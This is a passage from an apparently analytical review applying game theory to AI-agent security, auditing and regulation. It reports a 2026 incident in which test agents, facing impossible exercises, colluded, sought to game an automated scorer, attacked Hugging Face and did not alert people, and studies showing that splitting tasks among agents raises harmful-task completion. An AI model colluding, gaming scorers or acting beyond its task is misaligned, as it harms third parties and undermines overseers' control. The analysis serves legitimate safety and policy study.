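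If the partner is protected, the company's own protection removes its entire 20% risk of a breach and is worth 20. If the partner is unprotected, the company's risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44%, without protection and 30% with it. Protection is then worth only 14, because the company may suffer the loss anyway. The table shows each company's expected loss plus any spending on protection when protection costs 17, with the first company's total listed first.

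| | Second company protects | Second company does not |
|---|---|---|
| First company protects | 17, 17 | 47, 20 |
| First company does not | 20, 47 | 44, 44 |

The game has two equilibria in which neither company randomises. Either both protect themselves or neither does, and in each case neither company gains by changing its choice alone. A company should protect itself if it thinks its partner is more likely than not to do the same. Both companies prefer the equilibrium with protection, so reassuring each other, for instance by sharing security test results, may be enough to reach it.

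If protection costs 25, reassurance is not enough. Each company does better without protection whatever the other does, although both would pay 25 instead of 44 if both protected themselves. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the companies need a binding contract, a subsidy or a rule to make both protect themselves. Most of the benefit goes to the partner, because a company's protection is worth 14 or 20 to itself but 24 or 30 to its partner. Economists call such an effect on others an externality, and shared threat intelligence creates one too.

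The incentive shrinks further as companies add partners. With k unprotected partners, each with an independent 30% chance of passing on a breach, protection is worth 20 × 0.7^k, or only 3.4 with five partners. Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion for a whole population linked by contagion, where the shortfall in prevention grows the further a compromise can spread.

Companies can also limit what a partner's agent can pass on, which reduces the risk directly and makes their own protection more worthwhile. They might give that agent credentials that work for a single task, or stop their own agents from treating its messages as instructions. If such limits reduce the 30% chance to 10%, protection is worth 18 even when the partner is unprotected. If protection costs 17, each company then protects itself whatever the other does, and the bad equilibrium disappears.

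In the game, the number of attacks on each company is fixed. If attackers move from protected companies to unprotected ones, as Bono argues, the benefits to the partner would be smaller than these figures.

### How the arrangement of agents matters

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 arrangements of agents on browser, desktop and programming tasks. The attacker was a user who asked directly for something harmful. The arrangements differed in how agents communicated, how the work was divided and how much each agent could see of what the others had done. In a star, a coordinator instructs the other agents and they report back to it. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a mesh, agents communicate directly without a coordinator.

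The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, with four specialists in every arrangement except the single agent.

| Arrangement | Harmful browser tasks completed | Ordinary browser tasks completed | Harmful programming tasks completed | Ordinary programming tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 58.0% |
| Star | 31.0% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 48.0% |
| Star with shared memory | 33.0% | 95.2% | 23.8% | 38.0% |
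| Chain | 16.0% | 95.2% | 42.5% | 56.0% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 81.0% | 20.6% | 54.0% |
| Mesh with shared memory | 8.0% | 97.6% | 15.0% | 62.0% |

Most multi-agent arrangements were less secure than a single agent, but none was consistently the worst. The star was riskiest in the browser, and the chain was riskiest in programming. On the desktop, where the test included only 44 harmful tasks, a single agent completed two (4.5%) and a mesh with shared memory completed eight (18.2%).

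Hagag and colleagues think that dividing a task hides its purpose. A specialist agent told only to click a button may not detect that the click is part of a fraud. The browser results fit this explanation, because agents in the mesh could see the whole goal and refused far more often than those in the star. In programming, the mesh did worse than a single agent even though its agents could also see the whole goal, so visibility cannot be the only factor.

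The effect also depended on the model. In the browser tests, dividing the work between two specialists raised the share of harmful tasks completed from 9% to 40% for Qwen3-VL and from 27% to 42% for Llama 70B. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% under any division of roles, and Claude Sonnet 4 at most 7%. Training a model to refuse reliably therefore seems to protect against much of this effect, at least when a user asks openly for harm. The researchers did not test prompt injection.

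They did not test dedicated monitors either, but two of their arrangements differed in how often the coordinator could check the work. In one, the coordinator sent a whole plan to a single agent, and in the other it saw the result of each action before ordering the next. The extra checks brought little or no security, though they did not reduce performance. In the browser, harmful completions fell from 5% to 3% and ordinary work was unaffected. In programming, harmful completions rose from 23.1% to 25.0% and ordinary completions rose from 56% to 70%. The programming chain had the highest rate of harmful completions even though it included an agent that reviewed the code, perhaps because a reviewer that looks for bugs can approve well-written malware.

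Making a system more secure can still make it worse at ordinary tasks. The mesh without shared memory completed 12 percentage points fewer ordinary browser tasks than the single agent, although sharing memory removed that loss. Hagag and colleagues cite Peigné and colleagues, who use the term "multi-agent security tax" for the collaboration that a system loses when its designers make it more robust.

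These results complicate the common recommendation to give each defensive agent one narrow stage of the work. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal et al., 2026) reports an argument that this leaves each agent fewer possible actions and makes it easier to train. The survey's standard design for several agents has a coordinator and specialists with shared memory, much like one of the riskier arrangements in the table. A company can keep the benefits of specialists by restricting each agent's actions but not the information it sees. The agent that revokes credentials would then see the original message as well as the summary. This would help it recognise a suspicious request but also expose it to hostile text, so the permission system still has to limit what the agent can revoke.

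### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises in which each was supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models.

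Many of the agents had exercises that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for a way to pass by cheating. They believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work to check how they had reached the answer, and they hoped to find clues about this scorer on Hugging Face. OpenAI was not using such a check. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had other AI agents classify the motives of 100 attackers that joined in the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scorer, and for about 60 it was the main motive. Others mostly wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts.

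Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but METR found only one that refused to take part for that reason. A few considered alerting a person, but none did.

The break-in combined several of the failures described above. The agents colluded against instructions they understood, and most of them shared a model that responded to an impossible exercise by looking for ways to cheat. The attack also spread somewhat like contagion, with participation among the communicating agents rising from about 20% to over 90% within hours of one agent's first breakthrough. But no outsider had compromised the first agent, so a defence that screened only for hostile text from outside would have missed the cause.

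Communication made the agents much more dangerous than the same number working alone. Suppose a break-in requires two discoveries, and each agent has an independent 1% chance of making each one. With 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that at least one makes both is about 11%. If they share what they find, the group will almost certainly have both.

METR had to rely heavily on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read more than a thousand very long records. METR warns that these agents made mistakes and that it could not rule out deception. The classification of motives is therefore less certain than the number of messages.

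### A coalition, a team or one player?

In cooperative game theory, a coalition is a group of players who can make a binding agreement to act together and divide the gains. The agreement is stable if no member or smaller group could do better by leaving. Suppose three agents can each earn 1 alone, or 6 in total if they work together and one gives up its own task. If they divide the gains into shares of 0, 3 and 3, the agreement is not stable, because the agent that gets nothing would do better alone. An equal split of 2 each is stable, but it requires the other two agents to give part of their gains to the one that gave up its task.

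The agents in the break-in did not behave much like this. Some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk, but METR found very few cases of agents getting something in return. They also could not make binding agreements. Some signed their messages cryptographically, which could show who had made a promise but not force anyone to keep it.

Treating the agents as a single player is sensible for deciding how much harm the group could do, but it describes their behavior less well. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues explain that security analysts normally assume one adversary controls all compromised machines, because this is the worst case. The assumption has some support here, since about 95% of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model and METR did not notice any of them free-riding on the others' work. But the agents sometimes interfered with one another's work, and one accidentally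 impersonated another. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody answered.

Game theorists use the word "team" for players who have the same payoffs but different information. This probably describes the group best, although some agents also cared about their own results. One cancelled an experiment because running it might spoil the agent's score. Another hesitated to make a sacrifice until a fellow agent told it that its chances were already ruined. An agent with nothing left to lose may help the group even if it cares only about itself, so such sacrifices are weak evidence that the agents shared all their aims.

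Which defences look promising depends on whether the agents are modelled as a coalition or a team. Against a coalition, a company might offer members a better deal for leaving. This would do little against a team, whose members already want the same thing, but cutting the team's communications could greatly reduce what it can achieve. Coalition theory may be more useful when agents work for different companies, because their instructions give them different interests even if they run on the same AI model.

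### Populations that attack and defend

Some researchers study much larger groups, in which strategies spread because agents copy those that do well. Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, model a population in which every agent decides both whether to attack others and whether to defend itself. An attack costs c, earns b if it succeeds, and fails against a defended agent with probability p. Attacking defended agents is therefore profitable only if

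b × (1 − p) > c

If success is worth 1 and an attempt costs 0.4, defences that stop more than 60% of attacks make attacking them unprofitable.

Bashir and colleagues compared 100 agents that all interacted with one another with 10,000 agents on a grid, where each interacted with four neighbours. In the smaller population, attackers and defenders coexisted under a wide range of conditions. On the grid, one strategy usually took over, and agents that defended themselves without attacking dominated in many more cases. The researchers attribute this to clusters of defenders that resist invasion by attackers, and suggest organising defensive agents in local networks.

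The payoffs explain the results more simply. In this comparison, defending costs 0.4 and brings a benefit of 1 even when nobody attacks. Agents do better by defending whenever p is above 20%, whatever the others do. Once everyone defends, attacking is worthwhile only if the condition above holds. These best responses alone predict the three outcomes on the grid: undefended attackers when defence is very weak, defended attackers when it is somewhat better, and peaceful defenders when it is strong.

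Besides changing who met whom, the grid simulation also had 100 times as many agents, and they compared total payoffs from four neighbours instead of averages. Both differences make chance less important and help the more profitable strategy win, so a fairer test would hold both constant. The model's connections also transmit only strategies, so it cannot show whether a local network would limit the spread of a compromise.

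Population models are better suited to finding tipping points than to predicting how many attacks will occur. Suppose many companies play the interdependent security game with random partners, protection costs 17, and companies copy whichever choice has been cheaper. When 40% protect themselves, a protected company pays 35.0 on average and an unprotected one 34.4, so protection gradually disappears. When 60% do, the averages are 29.0 and 29.6, so protection spreads. A subsidy that raised the share from 40% to 60% could therefore end without protection disappearing again, provided that companies copy one another and can tell which choice was cheaper. Telling which was cheaper is hard, because the averages differ by only 0.6 and a single breach costs 100.

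## Inspection, liability and access rules

A rule can make companies protect themselves and their partners, but only if somebody checks that they follow it. Checking is costly, so auditors and regulators check only some companies some of the time. Companies can take this into account when they decide whether to comply.

### The inspection game

An inspection game is a game between a party that may break a rule and an inspector for whom checking is costly. Suppose a rule requires the company to have a person review its agent's riskiest actions. Skipping this safeguard saves the company 2, but it pays a fine of 8 if the auditor checks and finds the safeguard missing. A check costs the auditor 1, and an undetected violation costs the auditor 5 in harm and blame. The company's payoff comes first in each cell:

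| | Auditor checks | Auditor does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Company skips the safeguard | −6, −1 | 2, −5 |

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the auditor always checked, the company would comply, and the auditor could then save money by not checking. If the auditor never checked, the company would skip the safeguard.

In the mixed equilibrium, the auditor checks with a probability q that makes the company indifferent between complying and skipping the safeguard. The expected fine must equal the saving, so 8q = 2 and the auditor checks 25% of the time. The company skips the safeguard with a probability v that makes the auditor indifferent between checking and not checking, so 5v = 1 and the company violates the rule 20% of the time.

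Doubling the fine to 16 halves the rate of checking to 12.5% but leaves violations at 20%, because the violation rate depends only on the auditor's costs. Undetected violations now occur 17.5% of the time instead of 15%. To reduce violations in this equilibrium, a government has to change the auditor's payoffs. If a check costs 0.5 instead of 1, or a missed violation costs the auditor 10 instead of 5, the violation rate falls to 10%.

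An auditor that can commit to a checking rate cuts its average loss from 1 to 0.26. If it promises to check 26% of the time and the company believes it, skipping the safeguard loses the company 0.08 on average, so the company complies. With commitment, a larger fine helps because the auditor can check less often and still deter the company. If the fine is 16, checking 13% of the time is enough.

These results assume that every check finds the violation. If a check finds it only half the time, a committed auditor has to check more than 50% of the time. If checks find fewer than a quarter of violations, even constant checking won't deter the company, because the expected fine is less than 2. The same arithmetic applies if checks are thorough but courts rarely impose the fine.

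### Which institutions can commit

An auditor who has committed to a rate of checks is tempted to cut back, as a committed defender is, because when the checks deter violations, they find no violations. This temptation is easier to resist if someone else sets the rate. For example, the US Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 requires inspectors to visit every underground mine at least four times a year and forbids advance notice. Congress could still break this commitment by refusing to pay for enough inspectors.

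A company's own oversight office can commit to inspections by having software choose the cases at random and report every missed check to the board. Committing is harder for a private auditor if the company can end its contract. Attorneys general mostly act after something has gone wrong and choose which cases to pursue, so a company cannot easily predict its chance of facing a case. Regulators that set their own priorities each year can commit more firmly than attorneys general but less firmly than an internal oversight office.

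### Deciding what to audit

An auditor also has to decide where to look. Kim and colleagues propose using Stackelberg security games, which were used to plan the airport patrols, to allocate scarce audits at three stages of an AI model's lifecycle.

During training, developers pay people to rate a model's answers, and a dishonest rater can corrupt the results. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that corrupting 1% to 5% of ratings can meaningfully change a model's behaviour. They suggest that developers commit to rechecking ratings at random, with more checks on the most influential ones. Before release, an auditing organisation would divide human experts and weaker AI models among areas such as coding, medicine and law. After release, a company would assign its models to tasks, expecting attackers to target the tasks given to weaker models.

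In the proposal, the adversary can represent either a real attacker or uncertainty about where a model will fail. The two cases call for different audits. Suppose one team can check either a medical system, where a failure causes 9 units of harm, or a coding system, where it causes 3, and a check prevents the failure. Against an attacker who picks the target, the team should check the medical system 75% of the time, which limits expected harm to 2.25. Now suppose there is no attacker, and the medical system fails 10% of the time and the coding system 50%, so their expected harms are 0.9 and 1.5. Always checking the coding system leaves an expected harm of 0.9, while the 75% policy leaves 1.35, so planning for an attacker increases expected harm here because failures do not depend on the audit.

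Kim and colleagues report no experiments, and they list difficulties that would arise in practice:

- Auditors would have to estimate how much damage each corrupted rating does, although the data are noisy and keep changing, and raters may collude.
- Payoffs should reflect rare disasters as well as average errors, which are easier to measure.
- Human experts, weaker models and automated tests make different kinds of mistakes, and no common model covers all of them.
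- Many tasks combine several steps, so it is unclear what counts as one target.
- Records of past attacks are too limited to show reliably how attackers choose.

A government office that evaluates general-purpose models would face all of these problems. Some matter less for the company's auditor, who has a short list of permissions to test and can rank them by the damage each could allow.

### Changing incentives without inspections

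Fines after an inspection are only one way to influence how parties behave. Other instruments change different incentives and fail for different reasons.

| Instrument | Incentive it changes | When it does little |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | A company pays for harm it causes to others | Victims cannot trace the harm, or damages exceed what the company owns |
| Insurance | Safeguards lower the premium | The insurer cannot verify the safeguards |
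| Incident reporting | Other companies can repair the same fault sooner | Reports expose the company to lawsuits |
| Early access to strong models | Defenders can search before attackers do | Repairs are slow, or an attacker gains access too |

Liability doesn't require regular inspections. Suppose skipping the safeguard saves the company 2 but creates a 10% chance of causing 100 in damage to others. The expected damage is 10, so the company will keep the safeguard if victims recover their losses more than 20% of the time. Liability would also correct some of the underinvestment among linked companies, because each would pay for breaches it passed on.

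This incentive weakens when the damage could exceed what the company owns. If skipping the safeguard instead creates a 1% chance of 1,000 in damage, the expected damage is still 10. But if the company owns only 150, it can expect to pay at most 1.5, so it will skip the safeguard even if every victim wins in court.

Compulsory insurance can help, because the company then pays for the risk in advance. An insurer that can verify whether the company has the safeguard would charge about 10 more if it doesn't. If the insurer cannot verify this and charges every customer the same, the company has no reason to spend anything on safety. Insurers also face a risk when many customers use the same AI model, since one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once.

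Early access gives defenders a head start. According to *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave Mythos first to a group that included Amazon Web Services, Apple and JPMorganChase, and in June 2026 to another 150 organisations in 15 countries. With a three-month lead, a defender that takes two months on average to find and neutralise a weakness has a 78% chance of finishing before attackers start. The chance falls to 26% if the average is ten months.

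Wider access also gives attackers more ways to reach the model. Suppose each organisation has an independent 0.1% chance per month of letting an attacker use the model. Over three months, the chance that at least one of them does so is 14% with 50 organisations and 45% with 200. A developer should therefore prefer organisations that maintain widely used software and repair it quickly, because giving each one access protects many others in return for the added risk.

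### Adding users and regulators

The auditor's incentives determined the violation rate in the inspection game, so it matters who gives regulators a reason to enforce the rules. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models this with populations of users, AI developers and regulators. Users decide whether to trust a system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules properly. Members of each group gradually copy whichever strategy earns the most.

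In the model, safe development and user trust emerge only if regulators benefit from regulating well. Governments can reward good regulators, which works if the technology is not too risky for users. Alternatively, users can choose to trust a system only when its regulator is effective, which works if enforcement is not too expensive. The second solution assumes that users can tell good regulators from bad ones, which is doubtful when most of the evidence is confidential.

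The inspection game shows why an industry might want a competent regulator. Suppose a user gains 1 from a company that complies and loses 3 from one that does not. The service is then worth using if fewer than 25% of companies violate the rule. When a check costs the auditor 1, the equilibrium violation rate is 20%, so people use the service. If a check costs 1.5, the rate rises to 30% and users leave even the companies that comply. Companies therefore benefit when inspectors check their competitors, although each would prefer not to be inspected itself.

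Research on these questions is thin compared with research on attacks. Of the 116 papers on agent security that Chu reviewed, 16 concerned governance and alignment.

### The White House accord

The September 2026 accord is closer to a promise to be inspected than to an inspection regime. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by the end of the month. Minimum standards for technical controls are due by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

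Each company hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a client and expects to keep it for five more years. If a critical report loses the client half the time, it costs the auditor $5 million on average. If a false pass is discovered 10% of the time, the auditor will prefer honesty only when discovery would cost it more than $50 million. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors and describes a "giant loophole" in the deal. The question is a good one, though Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and could profit from stricter requirements.

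*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides experimental evidence for one remedy. The researchers assigned auditors at random to some polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors gave far fewer false passes than auditors whom factories chose and paid themselves, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. AI audits are harder to recheck than pollution readings, but the six companies could still pay into a common fund and let somebody else assign the auditors.

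The accord sets no legal penalty. With a fine of zero, the company in the inspection game would skip the safeguard even if the auditor always checked. Publicity or the threat of binding rules might replace the fine. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering giving the framework legal force. But *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, which makes the threat less credible.

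Even a credible threat of binding rules would deter each company too little. Suppose there are six signatories, binding rules would cost each of them 10, and a company that skips a safeguard gets a bad audit, which raises the chance of such rules by ten percentage points. Skipping the safeguard saves the company 2 and adds only 1 to its expected costs, so the company skips it, even though this also adds 5 to the combined expected costs of the other five.

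### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can force a company to hand over evidence that a voluntary auditor might never see. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which he considers "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

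The state pays for the case, so its lawyers do not depend on OpenAI for their income. The size of the penalty is much less certain. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, too little to influence a company of OpenAI's size. If it instead counted a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion. How the court counts violations matters far more than the amount per violation. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation in a separate suit over ChatGPT's risks to the public (PPC Land, 2026), but even that amount would only quadruple the $400,000 total.

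California's other demands may matter more. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Taking away the profits removes the gain from skipping a safeguard, provided the court can calculate that gain. An order to change practices works more like a commitment, because a judge can punish a company that disobeys.

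OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The complaint uses those publications as evidence, which could discourage companies from reporting incidents. Suppose reporting an incident costs a company $1 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and a concealed incident is discovered 20% of the time. The company will report only if exposure would cost it more than $5 million. If lawyers' use of reports raises the cost of reporting to $3 million, exposure would have to cost more than $15 million. A law could ease this problem by punishing concealment heavily and limiting how far a prompt report counts against the company that made it.

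A group of attorneys general from other states has also pressed OpenAI for more information, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. With several possible plaintiffs, it is more likely that at least one will sue, even if none can promise to.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows that an outside evaluator can see a great deal inside a company, though little of it may reach the public. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free. Anthropic's *An update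 on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they assess.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders have reason to want this number because faster progress leaves less time to test each model. Anthropic's public risk report in August had said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a best estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. Readers of the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

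Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. METR discloses in the report that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say when they depended on missing evidence. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other AI developers.

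Such redactions are only weak evidence that a company is hiding bad news, because companies also have good commercial reasons to keep harmless information secret. Suppose a piece of evidence is equally likely to be alarming or harmless, and a company removes alarming evidence 90% of the time. If it also removes 60% of harmless evidence to keep it from competitors, a redaction raises the chance that the evidence is alarming from 50% to 60%. Without the commercial motive, the company might remove only 10% of harmless evidence, and a redaction would raise the chance to 90%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report but wants Congress to demand the full version.

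The public has to rely on METR's judgment instead, and METR needs the companies' permission to return. METR's record gives some reason to trust it. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic later gave METR deeper access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left out the second finding.

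Companies do not always allow this much access. METR spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI had the right to redact. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigation did not cover earlier episodes during training or the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. In either case, a critical finding could damage the company's reputation, but METR had no power to fine it or delay a model.

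Evaluators also become targets as they gather secrets from several companies. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A regulator that requires deep access should account for what it takes to keep the evaluator secure.

### European rules

The European Union has stronger powers on paper than any of the American arrangements above. Its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

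For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If skipping a safeguard saves it €30 million, a 5% chance of the full fine cancels the gain. Public officials decide whom to investigate, so the provider does not choose its own inspector. The officials still need technical help, and some of it comes from METR, which also works with the companies.

The penalty is credible only if the Commission would use it against companies whose models Europe needs. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe how a US export-control directive in the summer of 2026 made Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, which in effect disabled the models for every customer. If European defenders rely on such models, a provider's threat to leave may discourage the Commission from imposing a large fine. Csernatoni and Pawlak want Europe to depend less on American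 models for security reasons, but having a better alternative would also make the threat of a fine more credible.

### How rules can fail

Regulators may come to serve the industry they oversee, which economists call regulatory capture. A draft US order in May 2026 would have given the government 90 days to review advanced models before release. After the industry objected, the order President Trump signed in June allowed 30 days, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the signed version, according to Fortune (2026). These events are weak evidence of capture, because a long review would also have delayed models that defenders could use. A rule that burdens small competitors without reducing anyone's risk would be stronger evidence.

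Companies can also comply for show. Suppose the company skips the safeguard and spends 0.5 on paperwork that gets it through 80% of checks. Its gain from the violation falls to 1.5, but its expected fine per check falls from 8 to 1.6. The auditor would have to check about 94% of the time to deter it, compared with 25% without the paperwork. The accord is vulnerable to this because a company can form a team and hire an auditor without becoming any safer. A direct test of the safeguard, such as sending the company's agent a harmless imitation of a hostile message, is much harder to pass with paperwork.

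For the largest risks, auditors may not know what to test. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies make few standardised, verifiable claims about safety, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. In the inspection game, this means a check is unlikely to detect a violation. The argument applies much less to ordinary security controls, because an auditor can easily establish, for example, whether an agent can revoke the security team's credentials.

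Many attackers are beyond the law's reach. A fine does not deter a foreign intelligence service, and a developer that closes a criminal's account can't take back a model the criminal has downloaded. Finding the person responsible can also be difficult. Csernatoni and Pawlak cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where about 17,000 people were behind more than 1.5 million accounts. Rules for companies can still reduce such attacks by making targets harder to break into, but liability will fall mostly on victims and suppliers instead of the attackers.

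Finally, a rule may slow defenders more than attackers. In Majumdar and Chavan's race to find a weakness, the attacker had a 50% chance of success at the original prices. If a new approval requirement raises the defender's average time to neutralise a weakness from two months to three, the attacker's chance rises to 59%. It returns to 50% only if the requirement also raises the attacker's costs by half, which it will not do if attackers ignore it. The export directive of 2026 had this problem, since it took two strong models away from law-abiding defenders while attackers could keep using any other models they had.

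## Whether language-model agents play as the theory assumes

Most of the game-theoretic models so far assume that players have stable payoffs, choose the best response to what they expect others to do, and randomise when the equilibrium requires it. Language models now make some of these choices, and researchers have begun to test whether they behave as these assumptions predict.

Any of these three claims could be true without the others: that agents built on language models play equilibrium strategies, that they perform better when somebody computes an equilibrium and advises them, and that equilibrium predicts what real attackers do. For example, a computer's advice may help a weak chess player win more games without showing how the next opponent will play.

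### Stable payoffs

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number should not change how anyone plays. In the two-machine game, the agent should watch payroll 5/7 of the time whether the possible losses are 10 and 4 or 10,000 and 4,000. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 10,000 games of a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of five models played against itself, with penalties multiplied by ten numbers from 0.01 to 1,000.

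| Model | Cooperation at its least cooperative scale | Cooperation at its most cooperative scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

The changes were too large to be due to chance, and their direction differed between models. The prompts also described each agent as cooperative or selfish. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when described as selfish than when described as cooperative. Qwen3 and Grok did so at every scale.

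The theory predicts no change in behavior only if the penalties are all that matters to the agent. The prompts described a police interrogation, which may have brought in other considerations. But a real agent also interprets numbers in context, so a company should check whether its agent acts differently when losses appear in thousands of dollars instead of dollars.

The story around a game also affects how models play it. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) found that adding explicit payoffs to realistic scenarios made models more self-interested. Given 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas with payoffs and no story, most models chose the equilibrium. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) turned a similar matching game into a story about a startup competing with a dominant company. Models then seemed less likely to consider the game-theoretic solution, and their choices became more erratic. Tests that use only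 payoff tables may therefore overstate how closely an agent follows the equilibrium when it reads alerts and mail.

### Best responses

To choose a best response, an agent must form an accurate belief about what others will do and then act on it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tests these steps separately. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played repeated games against opponents that chose their moves with fixed probabilities. The researchers trained simple statistical tools to estimate those probabilities from the models' internal activity. Playing the best response to these estimates would have raised the models' payoffs in about 95% of games. Llama covered 34% of the distance between random and optimal play, although its internal activity contained enough information to cover nearly all of it. The models also made poor use of the beliefs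 they stated in words.

Beliefs can also be wrong to begin with. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) tested models in games with hidden information, including small versions of poker. The models' stated beliefs were 0.25 to 0.29 away from those implied by equilibrium play, on a scale where 0 means perfect agreement and treating every possibility as equally likely would give about 0.35. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model learned to cooperate when it recognised that its opponent was copying its last move, but it misidentified this opponent in almost half of the rounds.

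A company could use ordinary software to calculate the beliefs, such as the earlier estimate that 38% of senders requesting a revocation are hostile, and put them in the agent's prompt. This may not be enough, because when Sobotka and colleagues put the estimates from a model's internal activity into its prompt, its choices changed but its payoffs did not reliably improve. Where the best response is easy to compute, software should also choose the action.

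### Random choices

In a mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities depend on the opponent's payoffs. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, used a game that separates this from the natural tendency to chase one's own largest prize. One player chooses Top or Bottom and the other chooses Left or Right. The prizes, with the first player's listed first, are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
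| Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

The first player should choose Top half the time, however large k is, because this makes the second player indifferent. The second player should choose Left with probability 1/k. At k = 8, all six models Foster tested chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of their replies when they could reason before answering. People make the same mistake. In Goeree and Holt's 2001 experiment with this game, 96% of subjects chose Top.

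In the samples of reasoning that Foster read, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 computed the equilibrium mix every time, but their reasoning then favored a single action. Playing a single action does no harm in one game against an opponent playing the equilibrium, because both actions have the same average payoff. It leads to large losses when an opponent can predict the choice, as when the company's agent always watches payroll.

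Foster also gave the models the probabilities and asked them only to choose actions accordingly. When one action was supposed to be more likely, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose it every time, and GPT-6 Luna chose the other action in just 6 of 960 replies. Showing the models their earlier choices made most of them alternate too often. When the prompt asked for equal probabilities, five of the six switched actions in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, rather than the 50% expected from a fair coin, so an attacker who saw one choice could usually guess the next.

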